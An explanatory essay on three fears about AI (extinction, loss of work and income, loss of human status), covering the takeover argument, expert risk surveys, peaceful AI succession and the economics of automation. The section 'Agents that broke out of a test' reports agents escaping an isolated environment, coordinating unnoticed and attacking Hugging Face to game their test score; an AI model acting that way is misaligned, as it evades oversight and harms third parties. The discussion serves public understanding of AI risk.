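# What people fear about AI: extinction, displacement, or the loss of human status

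## What the three fears are

People who fear artificial intelligence (AI) often fear different things. Some expect it to kill everyone, and some expect it to take their work and income. Others fear that human beings will stop being special, or that nobody will need them, even if they stay alive and comfortable. Versions of all three fears appear in talks that the British mathematician Alan Turing gave around 1950.

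Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, mostly argued that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Near the end, he conceded that people who oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they dislike it have plenty to dislike. He said that a machine might think better than we do, and that even if we kept it subservient, "by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would as a species "feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the "danger and humiliation" of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. That possibility doesn't trouble us, he said, because we have lived with pigs and rats for so long without their getting much cleverer.

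The remark about the power switch distinguishes the danger from the humiliation. If the owners of a machine can turn it off whenever they need to, most of the danger is gone, but the humiliation remains. Turing put the whole passage under the heading of "irrational arguments", meaning grounds for dislike that have no bearing on whether a machine could think, but he did not call the anxiety baseless. He wrote in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that if such machines came at all, they would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". He also observed that speakers on the subject customarily offer "a grain of comfort", such as the claim that no machine could ever write good English or feel the influence of sex appeal, and he declined to offer any. Such comfort would have helped only with the humiliation, because a machine without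 these abilities can still be dangerous.

The fear of losing work had come up four years earlier, in Turing's (1947) *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the ACE, an electronic computer then being designed. In a passage that Tech Monitor reprints, he predicted that the machine's "masters", the highly trained mathematicians who would write its instructions, were "liable to get replaced", because once a technique has become routine, anyone can turn it into an instruction table. He added that the masters might not want their jobs "stolen from them in this way".

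The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a recent petition from the Future of Life Institute, lists the same worries in a single sentence. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the petition's launch on 22 October 2025. The list appears in a note of context above the demand. It starts with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", continues with losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and ends with national security and "even potential human extinction". The demand itself mentions none of these. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The petition's page shows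 more than 71,000 signatures.

The two conditions do not protect all signatories equally. Consensus on safety and control would largely reassure someone who fears extinction. It would do little for someone who fears losing their job, because a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still do that job. They have to rely on the condition about public consent.

Supporters gave reasons as mixed as the list. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, collects some of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of a technology that its developers say might well cause human extinction. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, objected to AI "designed to replace people". Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity".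 Prince Harry wanted AI to "serve humanity, not replace it", which could express any of the three fears. A 2023 open letter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, dealt only with extinction. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the 2025 signatories as the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety, perhaps partly because the newer text lets each of them sign for a different reason.

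### What counts as advanced AI

The petition concerns superintelligence, which its page describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release says "most" cognitive tasks instead. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar. The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, takes AGI to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work a person can do on a computer, which he notes leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. "Advanced AI" is a loose term for both levels and the systems now approaching the lower one. The three fears involve different levels of capability. People who fear extinction usually have superintelligence in mind, while much less capable AI can lower wages.

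Late in 2026 the best systems are close to that lower bar, but uneven. Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November, "almost" AGI. It gave him a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but also a 182-page research paper that was not fit to publish. The research organisation Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's regular tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria the organisation applies to human work, but that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and again none met the employee standard.

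The pace of AI progress is harder to agree on than its current level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that the company is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data like OpenAI's to conclude that AI does far worse at real work than benchmarks and well-known forecasts imply.

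### Four questions

Extinction fear is the fear that AI will end human life or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Displacement fear is the fear that AI will take people's paid work, and with it their income and bargaining power. Status fear is the fear that AI will lower the standing of human beings, as a species or as individuals, even if nobody is harmed or made poorer. The fears differ in what people would lose, who would lose it, how fast, and whether money or safety would make up for the loss. "Safety" here means only that the machines stay under control and injure no one.

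| | Extinction fear | Displacement fear | Status fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would people lose? | Their lives, or humanity's future | Paid work, income, bargaining power | Standing |
| Who would lose it? | Everyone alive, and everyone who might have lived later | People who live by their work, some trades before others | The whole species, or people whose pride rests on a skill |
| How fast? | Suddenly in most tellings, though not by definition | Over years, trade by trade | Overnight after one public defeat, or by slow erosion |
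| Would money make it good? | No | For the most part | No |
| Would safety make it good? | Yes | No | No |

The fear of extinction also covers futures in which people go on living but humanity permanently loses its prospects. One way this could happen without a sudden catastrophe is gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

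The description of displacement fear includes "for the most part" because a monthly payment can replace a wage but not the bargaining power that comes from being able to stop work. Employees have that power over employers and, in large numbers, over governments. Somebody who lives on a payment depends on whoever makes it and has less to threaten them with.

Status fear is separate from the other two because its definition includes the words "even if nobody is harmed or made poorer". Without them, anyone could say that low standing is bad only because it leads to neglect or poverty, which the other two fears already cover. Turing's example with the power switch met half of this condition. He set physical danger aside and still found something to fear, but he did not consider money.

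### Telling them apart

People seldom say which fear they hold, and many hold more than one. One way to tell the fears apart is to imagine that one of the losses certainly will not happen, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the worry remains.

Suppose a translator who is frightened of AI is asked to assume that the machines are certainly safe. If she relaxes, she was afraid of extinction. If she doesn't, she is asked to assume as well that she will keep her present income for life, whether or not anyone hires her. Relief at this point suggests displacement fear. If she is still unhappy, and says she spent twenty years learning to do something difficult that a program now does in a second, the remaining worry isn't about survival or income, and status fear is the most likely explanation. Often the worry will shrink at each step without vanishing, as one would expect in someone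 with several fears.

The test is easy to misuse. Listeners tend to improve the imagined world more than the question asks, so someone told that the machines are safe may assume that jobs are safe too. "Work" also includes several goods, such as pay, company, routine and respect. The questioner has to restore these in the imagined world one at a time, or a yes will not show which of them mattered. The answer also identifies only what a fear is about, not whether it is reasonable or what caused it.

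Writers on AI already assume that a person can have one of these fears without the others. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed the political and economic risks. This complaint makes sense only if people can worry a lot about one kind of risk and little about the other.

### Three imagined worlds

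Real forecasts mix the three losses. Invented cases can keep them separate, and the following three each contain mainly one.

**The leisure world.** In this scenario, machines are safe, everyone has a good income, and no task needs a human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described something close to this in an interview with Coda Story. He expects a state in which "human labor is not needed for anything", and he compares the people in it to children at an automated Disneyland. The park exists for their enjoyment, but they do none of the work. The fear of extinction doesn't apply here, and the fear of displacement barely applies as long as incomes are secure. If an owner or ministry could withdraw those incomes, people would again have reason to worry about their bargaining power, so the scenario has to stipulate that nobody can.

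Many people would still object to the leisure world, mostly because of its effect on human standing. Some may instead share Bostrom's questions about what people would do all day and what would give their lives meaning. That complaint is slightly different, because a person could find life empty without feeling demoted, or feel demoted while busy and amused. Someone who likes Prince Harry's formula would have to decide which half of it they meant, since the machines in this world serve humanity but have also replaced it in everything that needs doing.

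In the **gamble world**, everyone keeps their job at the same pay, but there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. The 5% is an assumption, not an estimate. With about eight billion people alive, it means 400 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. Displacement fear doesn't apply here. Status fear need not apply either, because the danger might come from a narrow program that designs a pathogen and that nobody would regard as humanity's superior. Someone who is untroubled by the leisure world but appalled by this one is afraid almost entirely of extinction. Money can't remedy this danger, because there is no loss to compensate unless AI kills everyone, and then nobody is left to pay.

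**The cheap-machine world.** Machines are safe and worse than people at every job, but they cost so little that wages collapse. An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. An insurance clerk handles 100 claims a day, without mistakes, for $200. A program handles each claim for 2 cents but gets 40 in every 100 wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer 50 cents to fix. The program therefore handles 100 claims for $22, made up of $2 for processing and $20 for corrections, so the insurer has no reason to pay the clerk more than $22 for the same work. If the same thing happens in every trade at once, she has no better-paid job to move to.

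In the cheap-machine world, the fear of extinction doesn't arise, and humans as a species keep their status because they still do everything better than the machines. But they have lost income from their work. Individuals can still fear losing status, too. The clerk may find it more insulting to lose out to a bad program than to a brilliant one. One test is whether she would still mind if she got her $200 back.

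Of the three, the cheap-machine world needs the least from technology, though frontier systems in heavy use are not obviously cheap. OpenAI puts the median daily usage of one of its own researchers in October 2026 at $2,400 at list prices. That total is a poor guide to the cost of a single routine task, and prices are falling. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company's November model costs 20% less per unit of text than its predecessor, and by OpenAI's account it also scores higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

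## The fear that AI will end humanity

The 400 million expected deaths in the gamble world include only people alive now, but many writers who fear extinction worry at least as much about the future it would prevent. They usually use the broader idea of existential risk, which Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002) and defined as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

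The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, which he calls extremely horrible but classes as endurable. If the same regime could never fall, it would be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people alive under it. Torres (2015) explains in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that harm in Bostrom's sense has to reach beyond the present population to "all generations that could come to exist in the future".

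In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agent that humans create. So neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's requires the survivors to be human, which matters when the possible survivors are machines.

### Four losses

People who speak of extinction can mean at least four losses. Everyone now alive would die. Future generations would never exist. Human culture would end. Humanity would also miss out on whatever good a long future might have brought, which is the lost potential in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions.

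These losses usually come together, but they can occur separately. A plague that killed nine people in ten would cause more than seven billion deaths, yet the survivors might rebuild and avoid the other three losses. If everyone became sterile tomorrow, nobody would die of it, but there would be no more generations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from mass death, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment would destroy humanity's potential without killing anyone, since people may live on in material comfort but have no real influence over where civilisation goes.

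The expected loss from human extinction depends on whether one counts only the people alive today or also those who would have been born later. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing them all means 82 million expected deaths. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, just over 100 million people would be born each year, or about 100 trillion in all. The same 1% risk then also means an expected loss of about a trillion future lives, some 12,500 times the first figure. The million years is an assumption, but even 10,000 years would give an expected loss of about ten billion future lives.

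Sums like these explain why Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, wrote that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.99% would save an expected 820,000 people now alive and, on the million-year assumption, ten billion future lives.

Some philosophers don't count the future lives. They hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. The expected loss of 82 million lives from a 1% risk of extinction still counts on this view, but it is easier to outweigh. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so if safe AI could prevent all those deaths, it would save 82 million lives in less than a year and a half. Anyone who counts future generations would consider that benefit far too small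 to justify the risk.

### The argument for AI takeover

The route to catastrophe that writers discuss most is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power and disempower humanity. Misuse of AI by people and gradual disempowerment are separate routes. The argument for takeover has four premises:

1. AI systems will surpass humans in the abilities that bring power.
2. Their goals will differ from human goals.
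3. They will be able to overpower humanity.
4. Humans will not be able to correct them in time.

Bales (2024), a philosopher at Oxford, goes through much of this reasoning in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility deserves study.

Bales describes two feedback loops through which AI might surpass people. In one, AI tools can help researchers build better AI, which gives them better tools. In the other, profits from AI can pay for more research, which leads to more profit. He concedes that diminishing returns could stall either loop. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is more skeptical. He has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and Bales quotes him calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". But LeCun's technical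 doubt is about large language models, and he is trying to build more capable machines by another method. If he is right, AI may surpass people later and by a different route.

Other sceptics argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. Bales cites a reply that their results apply only to current techniques, and he doubts that anyone understands general intelligence well enough to be confident. The argument that AI could end humanity may not require general intelligence anyway. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, systems that fall short of humans in many ways can still be hard to control once people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions.

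A machine's goals can clash with human ones even if it hates no one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many systems that pursue goals would have a reason to acquire money, computing power and freedom from interference, because these are useful for almost any goal. This tendency becomes threatening if engineers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend, a technical problem that Bales reports is still unsolved.

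LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador replied to such worries in 2019 that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and does not follow from intelligence. This rebuts the fear of an AI that craves power, but not the argument from instrumental convergence, since a system with no urges could still do better at its task with more resources. A more serious objection is that training may work well enough to prevent catastrophe. Bales mentions several ways this could happen: developers' imperfect control may still secure a minimal respect for people, training may instil rules against harmful methods, and language models may make it easier to convey what people want. Nobody has shown whether any of these will hold in systems much more capable than their makers.

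How much reason an AI system has to seek control depends largely on how broad its goals are. Bales compares a stock-trading system that must give advice on one trade within the next minute with one that must make as much money as possible, forever and by any means. The first would gain little from controlling civilisation, while the second might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals like the second system's.

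Sceptics say the claim that AI could overpower humanity lacks detail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, disputes the popular scenario of an engineered virus. He compares making one to building with Lego without instructions, where adding one piece at the wrong moment makes the whole thing collapse. If engineering a virus were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too.

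Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a much smarter system could trick a human into building and releasing the virus. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI might use an automated laboratory instead. Larsen and Soares describe how an AI could get the virus made, but they do not show that the biology would work, which was Xing's point. Still, a system that surpassed every human biologist might find solutions that he cannot.

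Bales instead questions whether an AI would have a motive to attack or control people. An attack would risk retaliation, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, so the AI might do better by trading with humans. Systems too weak to control humans pose no threat of this kind, and very strong ones might gain nothing from human labour and have no reason to fear human anger. Only systems in between, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, would then benefit from controlling people.

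Very powerful AI systems may still be dangerous to people. They might use up land and energy that humans need, or change the physical world in ways that make it less habitable. But this has to be argued for, and Bales shows that it isn't enough to infer "humans lose power" from "AI gains power", because that inference confuses two meanings of the word. Gaining power over somebody means that person loses out, but the power to do things can grow for everyone at once, as when a researcher gets rich by curing cancer.

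Turing assumed that people could keep a thinking machine subservient by switching it off at the right moments. Some forecasters also expect that smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into action. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an off switch may not be enough, because systems can be spread over many places, people come to depend on them, and somebody has to notice the danger first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further in September 2026, when he described a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Christiano knows the field well, but his judgement is not proof, and the hope for early warnings is no better supported.

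Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that humans lose power. Bales sets extinction aside, though he notes that losing control would remove a safeguard, because people who want humanity to continue now make many important decisions. An argument for extinction must add that the systems would kill everyone or leave no room for them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this is a demanding condition, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances and some might adapt to almost anything.

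Small disagreements about the premises lead to much larger ones about the chance of takeover, because the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, ends up with a 6% chance of takeover, while someone who gives each 80% ends up with 41%. If both think takeover would lead to extinction half the time, they put the chance of extinction at about 3% and 20%.

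### Agents that broke out of a test

Until recently, most of this debate rested on theory and small experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to game it.

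According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the researchers running the test did not know this was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. The article also describes a change in the public argument, which people who predict an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing for most of the previous two years.

The Hugging Face attack supports parts of the argument that AI could take over. The agents pursued a modest goal by unauthorised means, much as instrumental convergence would predict. They also coordinated in large numbers without their supervisors noticing, which makes it harder to be confident that people would correct misbehaving AI early.

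But the agents' goal was about a test score. Nothing in the findings suggests that they wanted lasting power or had plans beyond the test, so they look more like Bales's one-minute trading adviser than his limitless one. The test was also designed to draw out hacking skills. Breaking into one company's computers is far less than overpowering humanity. Humans then found out, and outsiders could examine the agents' messages at leisure, which a system that had escaped correction would not have allowed.

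### What experts estimate

The incidents formed the background to a burst of public warnings in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, as Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner of the 2018 Turing Award, told the BBC that a figure of 10% did not seem unreasonable to him, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

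Some insiders give much higher odds. In a series of video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. SMARTmania notes that Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented.

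Surveys reach more people, but their questions differ. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks them for the probability that future AI progress will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reproduces this wording in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, covers the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has more recent figures from an expert panel, but for a less severe catastrophe.

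| When asked | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers (Portfolio) | The same | 10% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
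| May–June 2026 | The same experts | The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

Neither 10% figure is an estimate of extinction alone. The December 2024 figure covers disempowerment as well as death, so a researcher who expected humans to survive forever as well-fed dependants could truthfully have answered 90%. The 2026 figure concerns a disaster that could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive, and the panel gives it only on the assumption that AI soon matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

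The answers also vary widely around the medians. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. In 2023, according to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The results may also depend on who replied. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in its latest round and analysed 1,580 respondents. By its own account, it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that the survey's questions lean towards doom. Some evidence suggests that the form of the question matters. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential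 risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. The results don't conflict, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, but they suggest that researchers rarely think of catastrophe first.

When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, their median estimate was 10%, the same as the researchers'. He doubts that this is an independent judgement, because the models have probably learned from published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

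These percentages are estimates, not measured frequencies. No comparable event has happened, so there is no record of who forecasts such events well. The surveys show that a large share of researchers do not regard the danger as negligible, but they can't settle whether the true figure is nearer 1% or 25%.

### If AI heirs took over peacefully

Some people would not count every end of humanity as a disaster. In a peaceful succession, for example, AI is safe and nobody dies before their time, but people choose to have fewer children. At one child per couple, each generation is half the size of the last, so 8.2 billion people would dwindle to a handful after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Meanwhile, AI systems flourish and carry on science, art and exploration as humanity's heirs.

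The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed something like the end of humanity in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He regarded intelligent machines as our offspring, and expected them to inherit human culture without human genes and eventually leave biological humanity behind. Parents generally hope their children will surpass them, and on this view humans could take pride in machines that do the same.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has made the case more recently. He argues that no single authority runs the world, so none can stop the development of AI. He expects researchers to eventually figure out how intelligence works and to continue past the human level. In the long run, he says, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power. He concludes that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting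 it.

Sutton's argument is mainly a prediction, and predicting an outcome doesn't show that it is good. Death is inevitable, but few people welcome it for that reason. The prediction is also open to doubt, since governments have restricted dangerous technologies before without a world authority. Moravec's comparison of AI to children, if it holds, would justify welcoming the outcome.

The comparison with parents and children has weak points. Parents choose to have a child, but most people have had no say in whether companies build successors to the human race. The dwindling described above avoids this problem by assuming the decline is voluntary, which no one can promise. The heirs might also have no experiences. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children". If the machines feel nothing, they gain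 nothing from flourishing, and humans would have little of the comfort a parent takes in leaving a home to a child.

Many people are also simply attached to humanity and want it in particular to continue, just as someone may want their own language to survive even if another is equally expressive. The economist Robin Hanson regards such a preference for humans over AI descendants as a prejudice. The preference is about who exists, and people can hold it even when every individual life goes well.

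Of the four losses, peaceful succession would prevent the premature deaths. Human generations would still end. Whether culture would end depends on the heirs, and on whether it counts as continuing if machines write new poems in Portuguese or merely store the old ones. As for potential, Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe refers only to intelligent life that began on Earth, so thriving machines might qualify. Under Ord's definition, they would have to be moral agents. Human extinction might therefore not be an existential catastrophe under either standard definition. A violent succession might not count as one either if the machines went on to flourish, though it would involve killing 8.2 billion people.

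Anyone who is still unhappy with the peaceful version, even assuming that the heirs are conscious and love Portuguese poetry, could imagine the same gentle decline with no AI heirs. If that seems just as bad or worse, they are probably troubled by the missing human generations. If it seems better because nothing would have taken humanity's place, they are worried about being replaced, which is closer to the fear of losing status than to the fear of extinction.

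## The fear of losing work and income

People could lose their work to AI without anyone dying and without machines surpassing them, for example if machines were simply cheaper to employ. People who say that AI will take their work can mean several different losses, some much worse than others.

The smallest loss is that of a task, such as typing up invoices, which an accountant may be glad to give up. A job is a position with a particular employer, and it can disappear even if no machine can do all of it. If software does a third of the work of nine accountants, six can do the rest. An occupation disappears only when hardly any employer will pay for it, as happened to lift operators once passengers pressed the buttons themselves. Someone who loses a job in an occupation that is still in demand can use the same skills elsewhere, but someone whose occupation has disappeared has to start again.

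Labour's share of income can also shrink while everybody stays employed. This share is the part of an economy's income that people receive for working, and the rest goes to the owners of machines, land, patents and other capital. If an economy's income doubles from $100 to $200 and total wages rise from $60 to $80, workers are a third better off, but their share drops from 60% to 40%. If labour's share fell close to zero, people who own nothing might depend on a basic income or on somebody's generosity.

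The threat of replacement can lower pay even when no one is replaced. An insurance clerk who keeps her job, for example, might earn less because her employer could replace her with AI.

### Old tasks and new ones

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give an influential account of how these losses are connected. Their 2019 article *Automation and New Tasks* treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. They call this the displacement effect, and it lowers labour's share of income.

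Two other effects work in the opposite direction. In the productivity effect, automation makes goods cheaper, and customers spend some of the savings on things that people still make. New tasks also appear that people do better than machines, as when computers created work for programmers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect because it puts people back into production.

Suppose an economy always spends equal amounts on ten tasks, and people do seven of them. Out of a total income of $100, workers get $70. A machine then takes over one of the seven, so workers get 60% of income. Total income has to grow by almost 17% before they earn $70 again. If it grows by only 5%, they earn $63. But if a new task for people also replaces one of the tasks that machines do, workers get 70% of income again, and with the same 5% growth they earn $73.50.

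On this account, automation that saves little money can be worse for workers than automation that saves a lot. If the insurer alone replaced its $200-a-day clerk with the $22 program, it would save $178 a day. It could pass some of this on through lower premiums, and customers would spend the money on other things. A $195 program would replace the same clerk but save only $5 a day, so it would create almost no demand for other people's work.

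Two centuries of automation did not end employment. Farming employed most Americans in the early nineteenth century and employs fewer than one in fifty today, but other work replaced it. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute continued employment and rising real wages in past waves of technology to the breadth of human ability. People who lost one task could learn another that no machine could do yet.

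New tasks may not appear as fast as automation removes old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the loss of tasks to automation (displacement) and the creation of new tasks for workers (reinstatement) roughly balanced in the United States for four decades after the Second World War. In the following three decades, displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened. Even when the totals balance, the new work often goes to different people from those who lost work.

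### Why AI might be different

Earlier machines each did a narrow range of tasks. A loom could not keep accounts, so a weaver who lost work to it could look for work that no machine did. Some people argue that AI is different because it could become as general as a worker, and that wages will collapse as a result. This conclusion depends on several further claims: that AI will be able to do nearly everything people are paid for, that it will cost less than they do, that it will also take any new tasks that arise, and that customers and governments will not reserve enough work for humans.

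Current AI systems fall short of doing nearly all human work. Even on computer work, the best models did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff, and automating plumbing or nursing would also require capable robots. These limits are good reason to doubt that AI will replace everyone soon, but not to think it never could.

A job can also last a long time if it includes tasks that AI can't do. If AI does nine-tenths of an accountant's work and she still has to do the last tenth, she can serve ten times as many clients, and each hour of her time is worth more. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites evidence that automating some tasks can raise the value of human input into the others. But all the accountants keep their jobs only if clients want ten times as much accounting, and the protection ends if AI becomes able to do the last tenth.

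Cost is a separate obstacle to replacing workers. An AI system that can do a job may still be more expensive than a person after counting computing power, mistakes and somebody to check the output. People who fear displacement reply that these costs can keep falling, even below the lowest wage a person can live on, because a machine needs only chips, electricity and upkeep.

The claim about new tasks is the clearest break with the past. If AI can learn a new task as soon as somebody thinks of it, reinstatement no longer helps people. So far, some new work has gone to humans. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes research on freelancers after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.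 But programming work may not be safe either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on software engineering tests rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

Some customers will want a person to do the work, whatever machines can do. People still watch humans play chess, decades after computers became better at it, and many would want a human priest or judge. If buyers insist on spending 20% of all income on human work, labour's share of income cannot fall below 20%. In an economy three times as large, that would equal 60% of today's income. But people who own capital would do more and more of the spending, and they may prefer to invest in things like data centres than to pay for human work such as live music.

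A more modest version of the argument doesn't require AI to do nearly everything. If, for twenty years, AI takes over people's tasks faster than new tasks for them appear, wages may eventually recover, but too late for someone who was 45 at the start.

### What comparative advantage protects

Some economists answer that people would still have something useful to do even if a machine were better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why a country can gain from trading with a partner that makes everything more efficiently. The gain depends on how much of one thing each side gives up to produce another.

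Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or handle 100 phone calls, while a person can write one report or handle ten calls. The AI is faster at both. But if the person spends an hour handling calls, she frees the AI for six minutes, in which it can write ten reports, whereas she could have written only one in that hour. As long as the AI has more work than it can get through, it makes sense to leave the calls to her.

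The AI needs only six minutes for the ten calls that take her an hour, so no employer has a reason to pay her more per hour than a tenth of what an hour of the AI costs.

| Price of an AI-hour | Most she can earn per hour writing reports | Most she can earn per hour handling calls |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| $500 | $5 | $50 |

Competition would keep the price near $2 if anyone could add another machine at that cost. The price might reach $500 if chips or electricity were so scarce that users had to bid against each other for computing power. Comparative advantage preserves her work in both cases, but it doesn't protect her wage. With the same skill and the same work, she can earn $50 an hour at the higher price and no more than 20 cents at the lower one.

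Her 20 cents would buy more than it does now of the things that AI makes cheap. When an AI-hour costs $2, a report costs two cents, so her pay for an hour on the phone buys ten reports, and she could have written only one herself in that time. But food and housing take land and energy, which AI may not make any cheaper. Data centres need land and energy too, and their owners could outbid her. If a room costs $20 a night, she has to work 100 hours to pay for one night.

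Even her work is secure only if employing her costs almost nothing. A headset and a supervisor could easily cost more than 20 cents an hour. With a minimum wage of $10, nobody would hire her to answer calls unless an AI-hour cost at least $100. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that farmers replaced with tractors. Horses may have kept a comparative advantage in some farm work, but that work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

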